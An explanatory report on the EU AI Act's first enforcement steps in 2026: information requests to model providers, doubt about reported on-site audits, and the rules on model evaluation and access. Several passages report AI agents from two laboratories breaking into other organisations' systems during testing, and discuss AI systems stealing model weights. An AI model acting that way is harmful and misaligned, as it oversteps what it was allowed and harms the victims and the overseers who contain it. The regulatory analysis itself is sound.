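# The first enforcement of the EU AI Act and the reported on-site audits of September 2026

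## What is the AI Act, and which parts could be enforced in September 2026?

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, sent written requests for information to selected developers of advanced AI models, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). Reports also circulated in early September 2026 that European regulators had begun their first on-site audits under the Act, but no official statement or established news report describes a visit to any company's premises. What regulators could check that month depended on which parts of the Act already applied and which authority was in charge of them.

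### Bans, high-risk systems and transparency

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its rules apply in stages. Most duties fall on the provider, the company that develops an AI model or system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. Article 2, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers providers in "a third country" as well as those in the EU, so a laboratory in San Francisco or Hangzhou comes under the Act once it offers its product there.

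The strictest rules are bans. The European Commission's official overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists nine. Companies may not, for example, run social scoring schemes, indiscriminately scrape faces from the internet for facial recognition databases, or use AI to read emotions in workplaces and schools. Eight bans have applied since February 2025. The ninth covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Legislators added it in 2026, and it did not take effect until 2 December of that year.

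High-risk systems are legal, but their providers will have to meet extra requirements. A system is high-risk if people use it in a sensitive area listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, exam scoring, credit scoring or border control, or if it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a surgical robot. The provider will have to manage the system's risks, check the quality of its training data, keep technical documentation, guard against cyberattacks and run a quality management system. Before selling the system, the provider must also put it through a conformity assessment, a formal check against these requirements. These are the duties that legislators postponed.

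Lighter duties apply where the main danger is that people do not know they are dealing with AI. Article 50, as summarised by the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), requires providers of chatbots to make sure users know they are talking to a machine, unless that is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that software can detect it as artificial. Deployers, the organisations that use a system, must disclose deepfakes and AI-generated text on matters of public interest. They must also inform people who are exposed to an emotion-recognition or biometric-categorisation system. According to the Commission, most AI systems pose little or no risk, and the Act adds almost no obligations for them.

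### Models, and the systems that companies build on them

The remaining rules concern general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. Under the legal definition, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*, such a model "displays significant generality", competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products.

A model is a component of a system, which is the finished product that people use. Suppose a laboratory trains a language model and sells access to it, and a recruitment-software firm uses the model to build a tool that reads CVs and ranks applicants. The laboratory is the provider of a general-purpose model and must meet the duties for those models, whatever its customers do with it. The recruitment firm is the provider of a hiring system, so it will have to meet the high-risk duties once they apply. An official checking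 the laboratory would ask about training data, documentation and safety tests, while one checking the recruitment firm would ask whether the rankings disadvantage some applicants and whether anyone had tested for that.

The duties for models apply even if a company never sells its model separately. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model is on the market once it is first available in the Union, whether as a download, through a cloud service or inside an application. A company that offers its model only through its own chatbot therefore has two sets of duties, one for the model and one for the chatbot.

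All providers of general-purpose models must document certain information for the authorities and for companies that build on their models. They must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used in training, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

Providers of models with systemic risk must do considerably more. Systemic risk is the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The European Commission's examples include chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control over AI. These providers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft or tampering. They must also notify the Commission when they know they are developing such a model, according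 to the Commission's help desk for the Act.

Article 51 sets the test for this group, which is whether a model has "high impact capabilities". That is hard to judge from outside, so legislators added a presumption based on something measurable. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the consolidated text of that provision, a model is presumed to qualify if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, such as additions and multiplications. A machine doing a million billion of these every second would need about 317 years to reach that total. AI companies reach it in weeks or months by running many thousands of chips at once.

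The threshold is a rough proxy for capability, since developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same computation. Article 51 therefore lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on the Commission's own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts. It also requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary.

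Most providers of the most advanced models have signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document on how to meet these duties. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Signing does not settle whether a company complies. Recital 41 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the amending law known as the AI Omnibus, describes such codes as having "limited legal effect" and denies them any presumption of conformity. A signatory can rely on the code to show how it meets its duties, but the Commission remains free to conclude that it has fallen short. (A separate code, on marking AI-generated content, has more than 180 signatories and concerns the transparency duties.)

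### Who enforces which rules

Three kinds of authority enforce the Act. The AI Office is solely responsible for general-purpose models. It is part of the Commission, not an independent agency. Under the definition quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75*, every reference to the AI Office in the Act is a reference to the Commission.

The AI Office also supervises some AI systems, and the AI Omnibus changed which ones. The Office now has sole authority over a system when the same company, or companies in the same corporate group, developed both the system and the general-purpose model it runs on. OpenAI's ChatGPT, which runs on OpenAI's own models, is an example. The Office also supervises AI that is part of a very large online platform or search engine, a status the Commission assigns under another EU law, the Digital Services Act. The first rule has exceptions. Other authorities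 remain responsible for AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, and for certain systems that police forces, border agencies and financial institutions provide.

National market surveillance authorities enforce everything else. They check AI systems much as other regulators check toys or machines. Each member state must appoint at least one, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy regulator, supervises the AI systems that EU institutions and agencies use.

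In the recruitment example, the AI Office supervises the laboratory's model and a national authority supervises the CV-ranking tool. If the laboratory had built the tool itself, the AI Office would supervise both. National authorities would still supervise the employers who use the tool, unless those employers belonged to the laboratory's group. A national authority that suspects a breach in a system the AI Office supervises can ask the Office to step in, and the Office has four months to say whether it will. This division matters for any report of a visit because the legal powers to enter premises differ between models and systems.

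*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported a few days before enforcement began that the unit evaluating models had only 36 people. National authorities in some countries were in an even weaker position. Legislators cited delays in setting them up as one reason for changing the timetable, and in August 2026 the Commission was still reminding governments to designate and fund them properly.

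### The timetable after the AI Omnibus

Several parts of the Act imposed duties well before anyone could enforce them. Providers of general-purpose models have had duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission gained its powers over them only a year later. In between, the AI Office relied on what it calls technical compliance dialogues, which are talks with providers about how they were meeting the rules. The bans took effect eighteen months before the enforcement start date given in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

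Most of the rules for high-risk AI were also due to apply on 2 August 2026. The original Article 113, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113*, set that as the general starting date and allowed an extra year for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay as part of the AI Omnibus. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), a political agreement followed in May 2026, the European Parliament and the Council voted in June, and the amendments were published on 24 July. They took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

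The legislators postponed the requirements by sixteen months for the sensitive uses in Annex III and by twelve months for AI in regulated products. They said that the technical standards explaining how to meet the requirements were late, as were the national authorities, and that starting on time would have raised costs without justification.

| Date | What begins to apply | Enforceable in September 2026? |
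|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Eight banned practices; duty to support AI literacy among staff | Yes, from 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models | Yes, from 2 August 2026, except for older models |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission's enforcement powers over model providers; transparency rules | Yes, except for marking by older generative systems |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI for non-consensual sexual imagery and child sexual abuse material; marking by older generative systems | No |
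| 2 August 2027 | Duties for models on the market before 2 August 2025 | No |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the sensitive uses in Annex III | No |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products | No |

Exceptions for older products limited what regulators could check in September. A provider that put a general-purpose model on the market before 2 August 2025 generally has until 2 August 2027 to make it comply, as Wilson Sonsini notes. This probably mattered little for the leading laboratories, which replace their flagship models within months and so had newer ones on sale. Providers of generative systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to the systems' output. That grace period covered only the marks, so from August older chatbots still had to identify themselves as machines, and their users still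 had to label deepfakes.

The most generous exemption is for older high-risk systems. Under Article 111, as amended, the high-risk rules will apply to a system that was on the market before the new dates only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If one unit was lawfully sold before those dates, the exemption also covers later units of the same type and model. The recruitment firm in the example could therefore start selling its CV-ranking tool in 2026, leave the design unchanged, and stay outside the high-risk rules indefinitely. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030.

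No EU or national regulator could audit a company in September 2026 for compliance with the main high-risk duties, because those duties did not yet apply. An account of inspectors testing a hiring tool or a surgical robot against them that month cannot accurately describe AI Act enforcement. A national authority could still have examined the same hiring tool for a banned practice, such as reading employees' emotions, or for a breach of the transparency rules. The AI Office could pursue providers of newer general-purpose models over their documentation, copyright policies and training summaries, and providers of the most advanced models over safety and security too.

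## Did on-site audits begin in early September 2026?

There is no evidence that on-site audits began in early September 2026. On 24 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information under the AI Act, and on 1 September the Commission said publicly that it had written to more than 30 companies. No official statement or established news report in English, German, French or Spanish describes the Commission or a national authority visiting a company's premises under the Act in August or September. An undisclosed visit remains possible, but there are good reasons to doubt it.

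### When the requests went out

Published accounts disagree about when the requests were sent. The earliest date, Monday 24 August, is also the most credible. It falls three weeks after the Commission's powers took effect and comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers of general-purpose models. He also reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Although Mätzler wrote in December, months after the letters were sent, someone who represents model providers is better placed to know when they arrived than a journalist working from a press briefing.

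A report from the same week is consistent with his date. On Wednesday 26 August, Borak (2026) wrote in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, for the regulatory news service MLex, that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests. Borak cited a spokesman and called the requests the Commission's first regulatory move under the Act. The Commission had therefore sent the letters by that afternoon.

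News of the letters seems to have spread slowly at first. On Friday 28 August, Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026) reported that the AI Office had not pursued any company for misconduct, and described requests for information as something the Office could now make. This does not contradict Borak, because the Office could have sent 30 requests without accusing any company of misconduct. Axios may also have been unaware of the letters, since MLex sells its reporting to subscribers.

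Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, wrote about enforcement on LinkedIn over the weekend of 29 and 30 August. She said the companies were located across the world, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), an AFP report. She also confirmed the requests in an interview with the Brussels news outlet Euractiv, according to Nemko Digital's summary of 9 September.

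Wider coverage followed on Tuesday 1 September, when the Commission said it had written to more than 30 companies. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), published four weeks later by the minor Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web, places the announcement at the Commission's midday press briefing. This is plausible because AFP's report describes a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, discussing the questionnaires and responding to questions about OpenAI and Anthropic, as happens at such briefings.

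Regnier's remarks are the closest thing to an official answer on whether inspections had begun. He said the matter at this stage concerned requests for information and that dialogue with the companies was continuing, according to *More than 30 AI companies were covered*, an article on the Ukrainian site Kurs that credits the Commission and the Italian news agency ANSA. AFP also described the requests as a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation. Regnier left room for stronger measures later, but his description of the current stage would have been seriously misleading if officials had already been visiting companies.

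The accounts also differ on how many companies received which questions. Borak and AFP give a single figure of more than 30 companies. Nemko Digital, following Euractiv, reports that questions about security went to selected developers of the most advanced models and questions about copyright went to more than 30 companies. These versions are compatible if the figure of more than 30 covers everyone who received either kind of letter. The Commission did not publish the companies' names. According to TIC's en la Web, the Commission's reason was that these were only simple requests, which matches the title that Mätzler quotes.

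Later articles gave later dates for the requests. Mills (2026) wrote in October, in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, that the Commission had sent them on 1 September, which Borak's report from 26 August rules out. Mills probably confused the announcement date with the sending date. An image caption in Nemko Digital's article of 9 September placed the requests in "this week", which would make them later still. Someone who read only these accounts would conclude that EU enforcement had started with a new event in September. That may be why the on-site audits were reported as starting in early September, although no source establishes this.

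### Would a visit have come to light?

The main reason to doubt the reported audits is that there is no record of them, and audits would probably have left one. The written requests became public within two days of being sent, even though the Commission withheld the recipients' names. A round of visits would have involved far more people, including the companies' reception staff, engineers and outside lawyers, and at least some of them would probably have talked.

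The reports of AI Act audits don't give a company, country, exact days or legal basis, all of which are public for an earlier Commission inspection under a different law. According to the law firm Sorainen, the Commission carried out an unannounced inspection in Ireland between 2 and 5 December 2025 concerning the operator of the shopping platform Temu. It did so under the Foreign Subsidies Regulation, a law against foreign state support that distorts competition in the EU.

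The Temu case also shows why a lack of public reports does not prove that no audits took place. Sorainen's account of the Temu visit dates from July 2026, almost eight months after it happened, and was prompted by the Commission's preliminary view that Temu had failed to cooperate. The Commission would have less reason to disclose an uneventful visit to an AI company.

In mid-October, however, the Commission did not mention inspections when it had good reason to. Virkkunen spoke at the International AI Summit in Dublin, and Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes her remarks from Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). She said the AI Office had started enforcing the rules and gave its requests for information as an example. She was trying to show that the Commission was acting firmly after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic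 had broken into other organisations' systems, and on-site inspections would have shown this much better than requests for information.

National market surveillance authorities could in principle have carried out the audits instead of the AI Office, but many had barely started work. Germany's regulator for telecommunications, energy and other networks, the Bundesnetzagentur, became the country's market surveillance authority for the AI Act on 29 July, when the German implementing law entered into force (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). That left it about five weeks before the reported audits to choose a company, prepare a case and send inspectors.

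Other countries were further behind. *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the Commission's list of national contacts, last updated on 7 September, still showed several member states with no designated authority. Ten days later the European AI Board, which brings together representatives of the member states, met to discuss topics that included enforcement priorities and cooperation on market surveillance. That agenda is at least as consistent with authorities still working out what to do first as with Brinsa's interpretation that it was the operating plan of a regulator with a caseload.

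One of the better-prepared national authorities may still have made a visit, and could lawfully have investigated a banned practice or a chatbot whose users weren't told it was a machine. No evidence of even one such visit has emerged, however, and a single national check would be a much smaller event than European regulators beginning their first on-site audits.

### How a letter could become an inspection

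The Kurs article is the clearest example of how written requests could have come to be reported as on-site audits. Its headline calls the requests the European Commission's "first inspections", although its text accurately describes them as written and includes Regnier's explanation that the Commission was only asking for information. Anyone who read only the headline would reasonably imagine officials visiting an office.

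The wording may come from translation. The photo credit on the English page still begins with a Cyrillic word, and the usual Ukrainian word for an official check, *perevirka*, can mean anything from a review of documents to a visit. A translator has to choose between "check", "audit" and "inspection", and "inspection" most strongly suggests a visit.

English-language outlets had already used similar words for a power the Commission does have. The day after enforcement began, *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) used "inspect" for the Commission's new authority over models. *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* (JURIST, 2026) also described a greater power to "inspect advanced AI models". Both phrases are defensible, because the Commission can evaluate a model by testing it or examining how it works. But a model is software, so officials can test it from their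 own desks without inspecting a building.

"Audit" is an even looser term. Accountants, safety engineers and regulators all use it for checks that they may carry out entirely on paper, so a journalist could fairly describe 30 detailed questionnaires as the start of an audit. Someone could then have added "on-site" by mistake. The Commission's letters may have made that mistake more likely, because they asked how laboratories protect the physical infrastructure that holds their models, and people could easily misremember a question about a building's security as a visit to it.

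This explanation is an inference. No source traces the report of on-site audits to the Kurs headline, the August articles or any other text, and whoever first made the claim might have had something else in mind. But the explanation relies only on events that are known to have happened. The Commission's announcement and the supposed audits also both date to the first days of September, and both were supposed to be the first enforcement of the Act.

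### Earlier audits and fines that could not have happened

Several accounts of AI Act audits and fines were already online by September, so another could easily look plausible. Three of them are on the same free web-hosting service, and none names a company that a reader could contact. They are useful here only as examples of unreliable claims. They contradict the law, whereas the September report describes something that at least some authorities could lawfully have done by then.

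*EU AI Act 2026* (2026), dated 22 June, announced a first major wave of compliance audits of high-risk systems in healthcare, finance and public services. It claimed that regulators were reviewing companies' risk management, documentation and training data. The Act will impose requirements on high-risk systems in all three areas, but under every version of the timetable, those requirements did not yet apply in June 2026. Even the original start date, 2 August, was still six weeks away.

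By then the legislators had also agreed to postpone the AI Act's high-risk rules until at least December 2027. The article nevertheless said that the first audit results would appear later in 2026. A company might have hired its own auditors to prepare for the rules, and a medical regulator might have checked an AI product under medical law, but neither would have been enforcement of the high-risk rules.

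The story about fines is more elaborate. According to *First EU AI Act Fines Issued* (2026), published on the site Praesum.ai, the Commission issued its first three enforcement decisions on 14 February 2026. The supposed fines were €7.2 million for a German insurer, €6.8 million for a Dutch seller of recruitment software and €4.4 million for a Belgian public body, which add up to the advertised total of €18.4 million. The article includes a lesson for managers with each case and ends with a pitch to company boards.

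The account is almost entirely wrong, although its precise figures make it look researched. All three cases concern missing paperwork or human oversight for high-risk systems, and even under the original timetable, those duties would not apply until more than five months after 14 February. The article itself describes the systems as already in use "before the compliance deadlines expired", which means the companies were not yet late. The alleged date of the decisions was also a Saturday, an odd day for the Commission to announce its first fines under a major new law.

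The Commission was also the wrong authority. National regulators enforce the rules for most AI systems, as the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) noted a month after the supposed fines. The article mentions nothing that would have put the insurer's claims software, the recruitment tool or the public body's grant-assessment system under the Commission.

The account may have credited the Commission with decisions by national regulators. That would not make the German case plausible, because the Bundesnetzagentur did not receive its powers until the end of July. It also would not change the fact that the duties did not yet apply.

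The Commission could not have imposed a fine in February, even on a provider of a general-purpose model, because its powers over those companies began on 2 August. It adopted the detailed rules for conducting its own proceedings only on 20 July, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). Borak also described the August letters as the Commission's first regulatory move under the Act, which could not be true if it had already issued three fines.

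*EU AI Act Enforcement Rollout*, a third page, is closer to the truth. When it was written, before August 2026, the AI Office was holding technical compliance dialogues with the major model providers, but as Lawfare explains, it could not compel anyone to answer until 2 August. The page described these voluntary talks as compulsory, saying that the Office was already "conducting audits" of the providers and requiring transparency reports from them. The September report may have made a similar mistake by describing compulsory letters as visits.

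## What did the Commission ask the AI companies?

The Commission asked developers of the most advanced models how they keep those models safe and secure, and asked a wider group of companies how they comply with the rules on copyright and training data. The text of the letters is not public. The fullest account comes from Virkkunen, who described both sets of questions in an interview reported in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August.

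### Questions about safety and security

Virkkunen said the Commission wanted to know whether laboratories had good cybersecurity and physical protection for their models. Her main concern was theft by a person or an AI. The Commission also asked how much access developers give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside the company, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

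Mätzler confirms that the Commission asked providers of models with systemic risk additional questions about Article 55, which sets out their extra duties. Article 53 sets out the duties of general-purpose model providers more broadly, including those on copyright and training data. The reported questions roughly match these duties as follows.

| Question | Duty behind it |
|---|---|
| How does the company prevent theft of the model? | Adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure (Article 55) |
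| What access do outside evaluators get? | Evaluation of the model, including adversarial testing (Article 55) |
| What does the company do with outside safety recommendations? | Assessment and reduction of systemic risks (Article 55) |
| How does the company monitor use after release? | Reduction of systemic risks; tracking and reporting of serious incidents (Article 55) |
| How does the company comply with copyright law? | Copyright policy (Article 53) |
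| Has the company published its training summary? | Public summary of training content (Article 53) |

The question about outside evaluators has the weakest basis in the Act. Article 55 requires adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful, but it does not require the testers to come from outside the company. Signatories to the Code of Practice do commit to outside evaluation, with some exceptions, so their answers would show whether they had kept that commitment. A company that had not signed could reply that it tests its models in-house, and the AI Office would then have to judge whether that testing was good enough.

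The amount of access matters because evaluators learn much less from typing questions into the public chatbot than from testing the model with its safety filters switched off. The company's response to their findings also matters. If evaluators warned a laboratory that its model gave useful help with a biological weapon, and the laboratory released the model unchanged, the laboratory would struggle to show that it had reduced the risk. If it had good reasons for not acting on the warning, the AI Office would want to see a record of them.

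Monitoring after release supports the duty to report serious incidents, since a company can report only the incidents it notices. A company that runs its model on its own servers can look for signs of misuse, but one that publishes its model for download cannot see most of what people do with it, so its answer to the Commission would have to rely on other sources, such as reports from users and researchers.

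In July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into other companies' systems. A model that can do that might also be able to copy files out of its developer's systems, which makes theft by an AI easier to take seriously. The Star reported that both companies' models were being tested at the time of the break-ins, but the topics Virkkunen listed did not include how laboratories contain a model during testing. The letters may still have covered it.

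### Questions about copyright and training data

The second set of questions concerned duties under Article 53, which apply to a much larger group of companies. The article requires a copyright policy that covers how the company finds and respects the notices rightsholders use to keep their work out of AI training. Developers who release their models under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some of the documentation duties, but they still need a copyright policy and a summary of the content used for training.

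Euractiv reports that many laboratories had published only sketchy summaries or none at all. Virkkunen said the Commission had contacted developers who had not published the training-data form or had not answered its informal requests about copyright. TIC's en la Web reports that this set of requests was aimed especially at companies that had stayed out of the voluntary talks with the AI Office.

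The Commission seems to have chosen which companies to ask about copyright because it already knew of gaps. Anyone can check whether a company has published a summary, so the AI Office could identify those that hadn't before it wrote to anyone. It could not do the same for security, because outsiders cannot see most of a laboratory's protections against theft.

A missing summary is not always a breach, because older models have until August 2027 to comply. An official would first need to know when the company released the model. Even a complete summary describes the training content in general terms and does not list every work. A novelist might learn that a laboratory had used large collections of books without learning whether her own were among them. The AI Office can seek the omitted details through a request for information.

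### Who received the questions

The Commission most likely sent letters to more than 30 companies in total, although Euractiv gives that figure only for the copyright questions. Borak uses it for the requests about safety, security and model training together, and GRIP's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* also gives a single total of over 30 providers.

Mätzler's phrase "additional questions" suggests that providers of the most advanced models received the security questions on top of the general ones. In that case, the total was still about 30 companies. On Virkkunen's account, however, a leading laboratory that had published its summary and answered the informal requests would have had no obvious reason to receive the copyright questions, so a few companies may have received only the security ones. The total would then be slightly higher than the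 number of companies asked about copyright, though "more than 30" could still describe both.

On either reading of the figure, fewer than 30 companies received the security questions and had to explain how they prevent model theft. The exact number is not public.

The Commission has not confirmed which companies received requests. Virkkunen confirmed only that some developers of the "most advanced" models had received them. Euractiv asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral whether the Commission had contacted them, and none replied immediately. Euractiv's choice of companies is not evidence that they received requests. Bot Mutiny reported in an October headline that the AI Office was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic, but this does not establish that either company received one of the August letters.

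Some of the best-known laboratories may not have received requests. Virkkunen said the Commission did not send requests to every provider because it had already been in very close dialogue with some. A company's absence from the list could therefore mean that it had already told the AI Office a good deal.

### How a request under Article 91 works

Article 91 lets the Commission demand information from providers of general-purpose models. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 91*, the Commission can ask for the documentation that providers must already keep under Articles 53 and 55, and for any additional information it needs to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. The second category is broad, but a company could object to a question unrelated to its compliance.

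The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before sending a request for information. The Scientific Panel can ask the Commission to send a request if the panel gives good reasons and needs the information for its own work. None of the accounts of the August letters mentions the panel, so the Commission probably acted on its own initiative.

The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline for replying, and the fines for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The provider or its representative must answer. A company's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the company remains fully responsible for what they write.

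Article 91 does not specify how long a company has to reply. The European Commission's implementing regulation, which had been in force for two weeks when the letters went out, adds some general rules but no minimum period. The period starts on the working day after the company receives the letter, so for a letter received on Monday 24 August it would have started on Tuesday 25 August. A company can ask for more time if it gives reasons before the deadline passes, and the Commission must consider whether the delay would harm its investigation. The deadlines in the August letters are not public.

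Companies have to send their answers digitally with a qualified electronic signature, which EU law treats as equivalent to a handwritten one. An answer counts as received on the day the Commission acknowledges it, so a company that sends its files on the final evening risks missing the deadline. If a file does not open, contains malware or has a signature that the Commission cannot verify, it counts as not received, but the Commission must tell the company and let it fix the problem.

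Article 101 of the AI Act allows the Commission to fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a request for information, or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. Even a laboratory with excellent security could be fined for describing it falsely. The maximum fine is the same as for breaking the Act's main rules on models.

An answer is incorrect if, for example, a laboratory says that it encrypts every copy of a model when it does not. It is incomplete if the laboratory describes its main data centre but leaves out a second one. It is misleading, even if every word is true, if the laboratory says that an outside firm tested its security but does not mention that the firm tested only the office network.

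### Could a company ignore a "simple" request?

The title of the letters, "Simple request for information", suggests that companies could choose whether to answer. In several areas of EU law, including competition law and the Digital Services Act, the Commission can ask for information either by formal decision, which companies must answer, or by simple request, which they do not have to answer. They can still be fined for answering a simple request incorrectly.

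A new article that the AI Omnibus added to the AI Act makes this distinction, but Article 91 and the implementing regulation do not. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 75a*, the AI Office can request information about the AI systems it supervises "by simple request or by decision". A simple request must tell the company that it need not reply, but that any reply must be correct and not misleading. A decision must mention the fines for incomplete answers and the company's right to have the EU's Court of Justice review it.

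A company's duty to answer the AI Office depends on whether the request concerns a system or a model. OpenAI could decline to answer a simple request about whether ChatGPT tells users that they are talking to a machine, because that concerns a system. A request about how OpenAI protects the model behind ChatGPT would fall under Article 91, under which the provider "shall supply the information requested".

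The August letters almost certainly fall under Article 91. Mätzler says they went to providers of general-purpose models, and TIC's en la Web names Article 91 as their legal basis. The only hint of another basis is that *More than 30 AI companies were covered* mentions the labelling of AI-generated content, a duty that applies to systems. But it mentions labelling while explaining the Act's rules, and no other account says the Commission asked about it.

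So a company that ignored its letter would have been breaking the law, regardless of the title. In practice, the Commission would probably have sent it a second request before imposing a fine. Euractiv reports that the Commission can do this when a request goes unanswered, and that companies risk a fine if they fail to answer the second one. Article 101 does not require this step, so Euractiv is probably describing how the Commission intends to proceed, as it does under other laws. The word "simple" in the title might also help a company that failed to reply, because the Commission can fine it only for acting intentionally or negligently, and the company could argue that the title had misled it.

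### An example: protecting a model's weights

An invented example that closely follows Virkkunen's description is the AI Office asking a laboratory how it prevents people or AI systems from copying the weights of its best model. Weights are the numbers that a model learns during training. Anyone who copies the files that store them can run the model without the developer's monitoring and can often remove its safeguards.

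To answer fully, a laboratory would first list every place that holds a copy of the weights, including backups and cloud companies' servers. It would say which employees can read the files, who approves their access and how quickly they lose it when they change jobs. It would also explain how it encrypts the weights and who controls the keys. The weights of a leading model can take up hundreds of gigabytes or more, so the laboratory should also say whether it limits how much data can leave its servers and whether a large transfer sets off an alarm.

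Since the Commission is also worried about theft by AI, the answer would need to cover the laboratory's own agents. Many of them write code and run experiments on the same network, so an official would want to know whether any can reach the weights and what would stop them from sending the files elsewhere. The laboratory should support its descriptions with access logs, contracts with its data centres, and the latest report from a team it hired to try to steal the weights, with a list of the weaknesses that team found and the date the laboratory fixed each one.

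An official could learn a lot from this without visiting the laboratory. If the laboratory said that 40 employees had access but its logs showed 65 accounts, it would have to explain the difference. If the testers had examined the previous model's servers, their report would be of little use for assessing the current ones. And if the laboratory could not list all the copies, the official could reasonably conclude that it was not protecting them adequately.

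The official could not conclude that nobody had stolen the weights, because a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place and the laboratory may not know it happened. The documents also would not prove that the protections work as described, which the AI Office would have to check using its other powers. Even if the answer were truthful and complete, the official would still have to decide whether the security was "adequate", for which the Act sets no numerical test. An admission of poor security would be stronger evidence than a claim of good security, because a company has little reason to make itself look worse than it is.

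## Can the AI Office enter an AI company's premises?

The AI Office can enter a company's premises in the EU to check an AI system it supervises, such as a chatbot running on the company's own model. It has no express power to enter premises to check the model itself. The August letters were about models, so officials unhappy with an answer could have demanded access to the model but would have needed the company's permission to visit.

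### Testing a model under Article 92

According to Lawfare, the AI Office can first request information from a model provider, then evaluate the model, then require changes. The evaluation is the closest of these to an inspection, because officials examine the model themselves rather than rely on the company's account.

*Article 92*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, allows the AI Office to evaluate a model in two situations. The first is when the Office has requested information under Article 91 and still cannot tell whether the provider complies. The second is when it is investigating systemic risks, especially after the Scientific Panel has sent it a formal warning called a qualified alert. The second applies only to models with systemic risk, but the Office does not have to request information first. In both cases, it must consult the European AI Board but does not need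 the Board's approval.

The Commission can ask for access through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let other companies' software send questions to a model and receive answers. It can also ask for "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Testers can use an ordinary API to put thousands of questions to a model automatically, but they usually see only what a paying customer would see. They need deeper access to test the model with its safety filters switched off.

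A request for access must give reasons and the same kind of details as a request for information. Before sending one, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider about its internal testing and safeguards. It would probably talk to the provider first, since the European Commission calls its less formal technical compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice". According to Wilson Sonsini, the Office has said that these less formal talks may intensify now that it has formal powers. Talking first would also help officials, who need to know how a company stores and runs its model before they can specify the access they want.

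### The detailed rules on access

Article 92 requires the Commission to adopt detailed rules for evaluations, and it published a draft on 12 March 2026. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026) said companies could now read how the authorities intended to "knock on their door", but the phrase was figurative. The article's long account of the draft mentions no power to enter a building, and the final regulation contains none. It took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, eight days after the Commission's powers over models began.

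Under the European Commission's final rules, a decision requesting access must specify the technical means, the components and the deadline. It can also set minimum speeds, which would stop a company from offering a connection too slow for serious testing. The access can extend to the source code, the weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model. Testers can also ask to inspect and change the state of the system while using it, and to have every level of access that the company's employees have.

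CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for technology and communications companies, objected that this part of the draft amounted to unlimited access. It wanted APIs to be the preferred method and all access to be a last resort, because deeper access could expose trade secrets. The Commission kept the whole list and made explicit that access is "not limited to" what employees have. But the final text also requires access to be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives, so a provider could resist if, for example, the Commission asked for a model's weights to check a copyright policy.

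The argument about logs is harder to settle. The Commission can require a provider to disable any logging that would record what the testers do, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. It has good reason to do so, because a company that could see the test questions could train its model to pass them. CCIA Europe replied that companies need logs to monitor security, and that Article 55 itself requires providers of the most advanced models to have adequate cybersecurity.

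That objection is serious because an unrecorded connection to a model's weights would be useful to a thief, and the August letters asked laboratories how they prevent theft. CCIA Europe suggested controlled testing environments that would keep the logs while protecting the testers' confidentiality. The Commission did not require them, but it dropped the draft's reference to removing logging measures and now refers only to disabling them.

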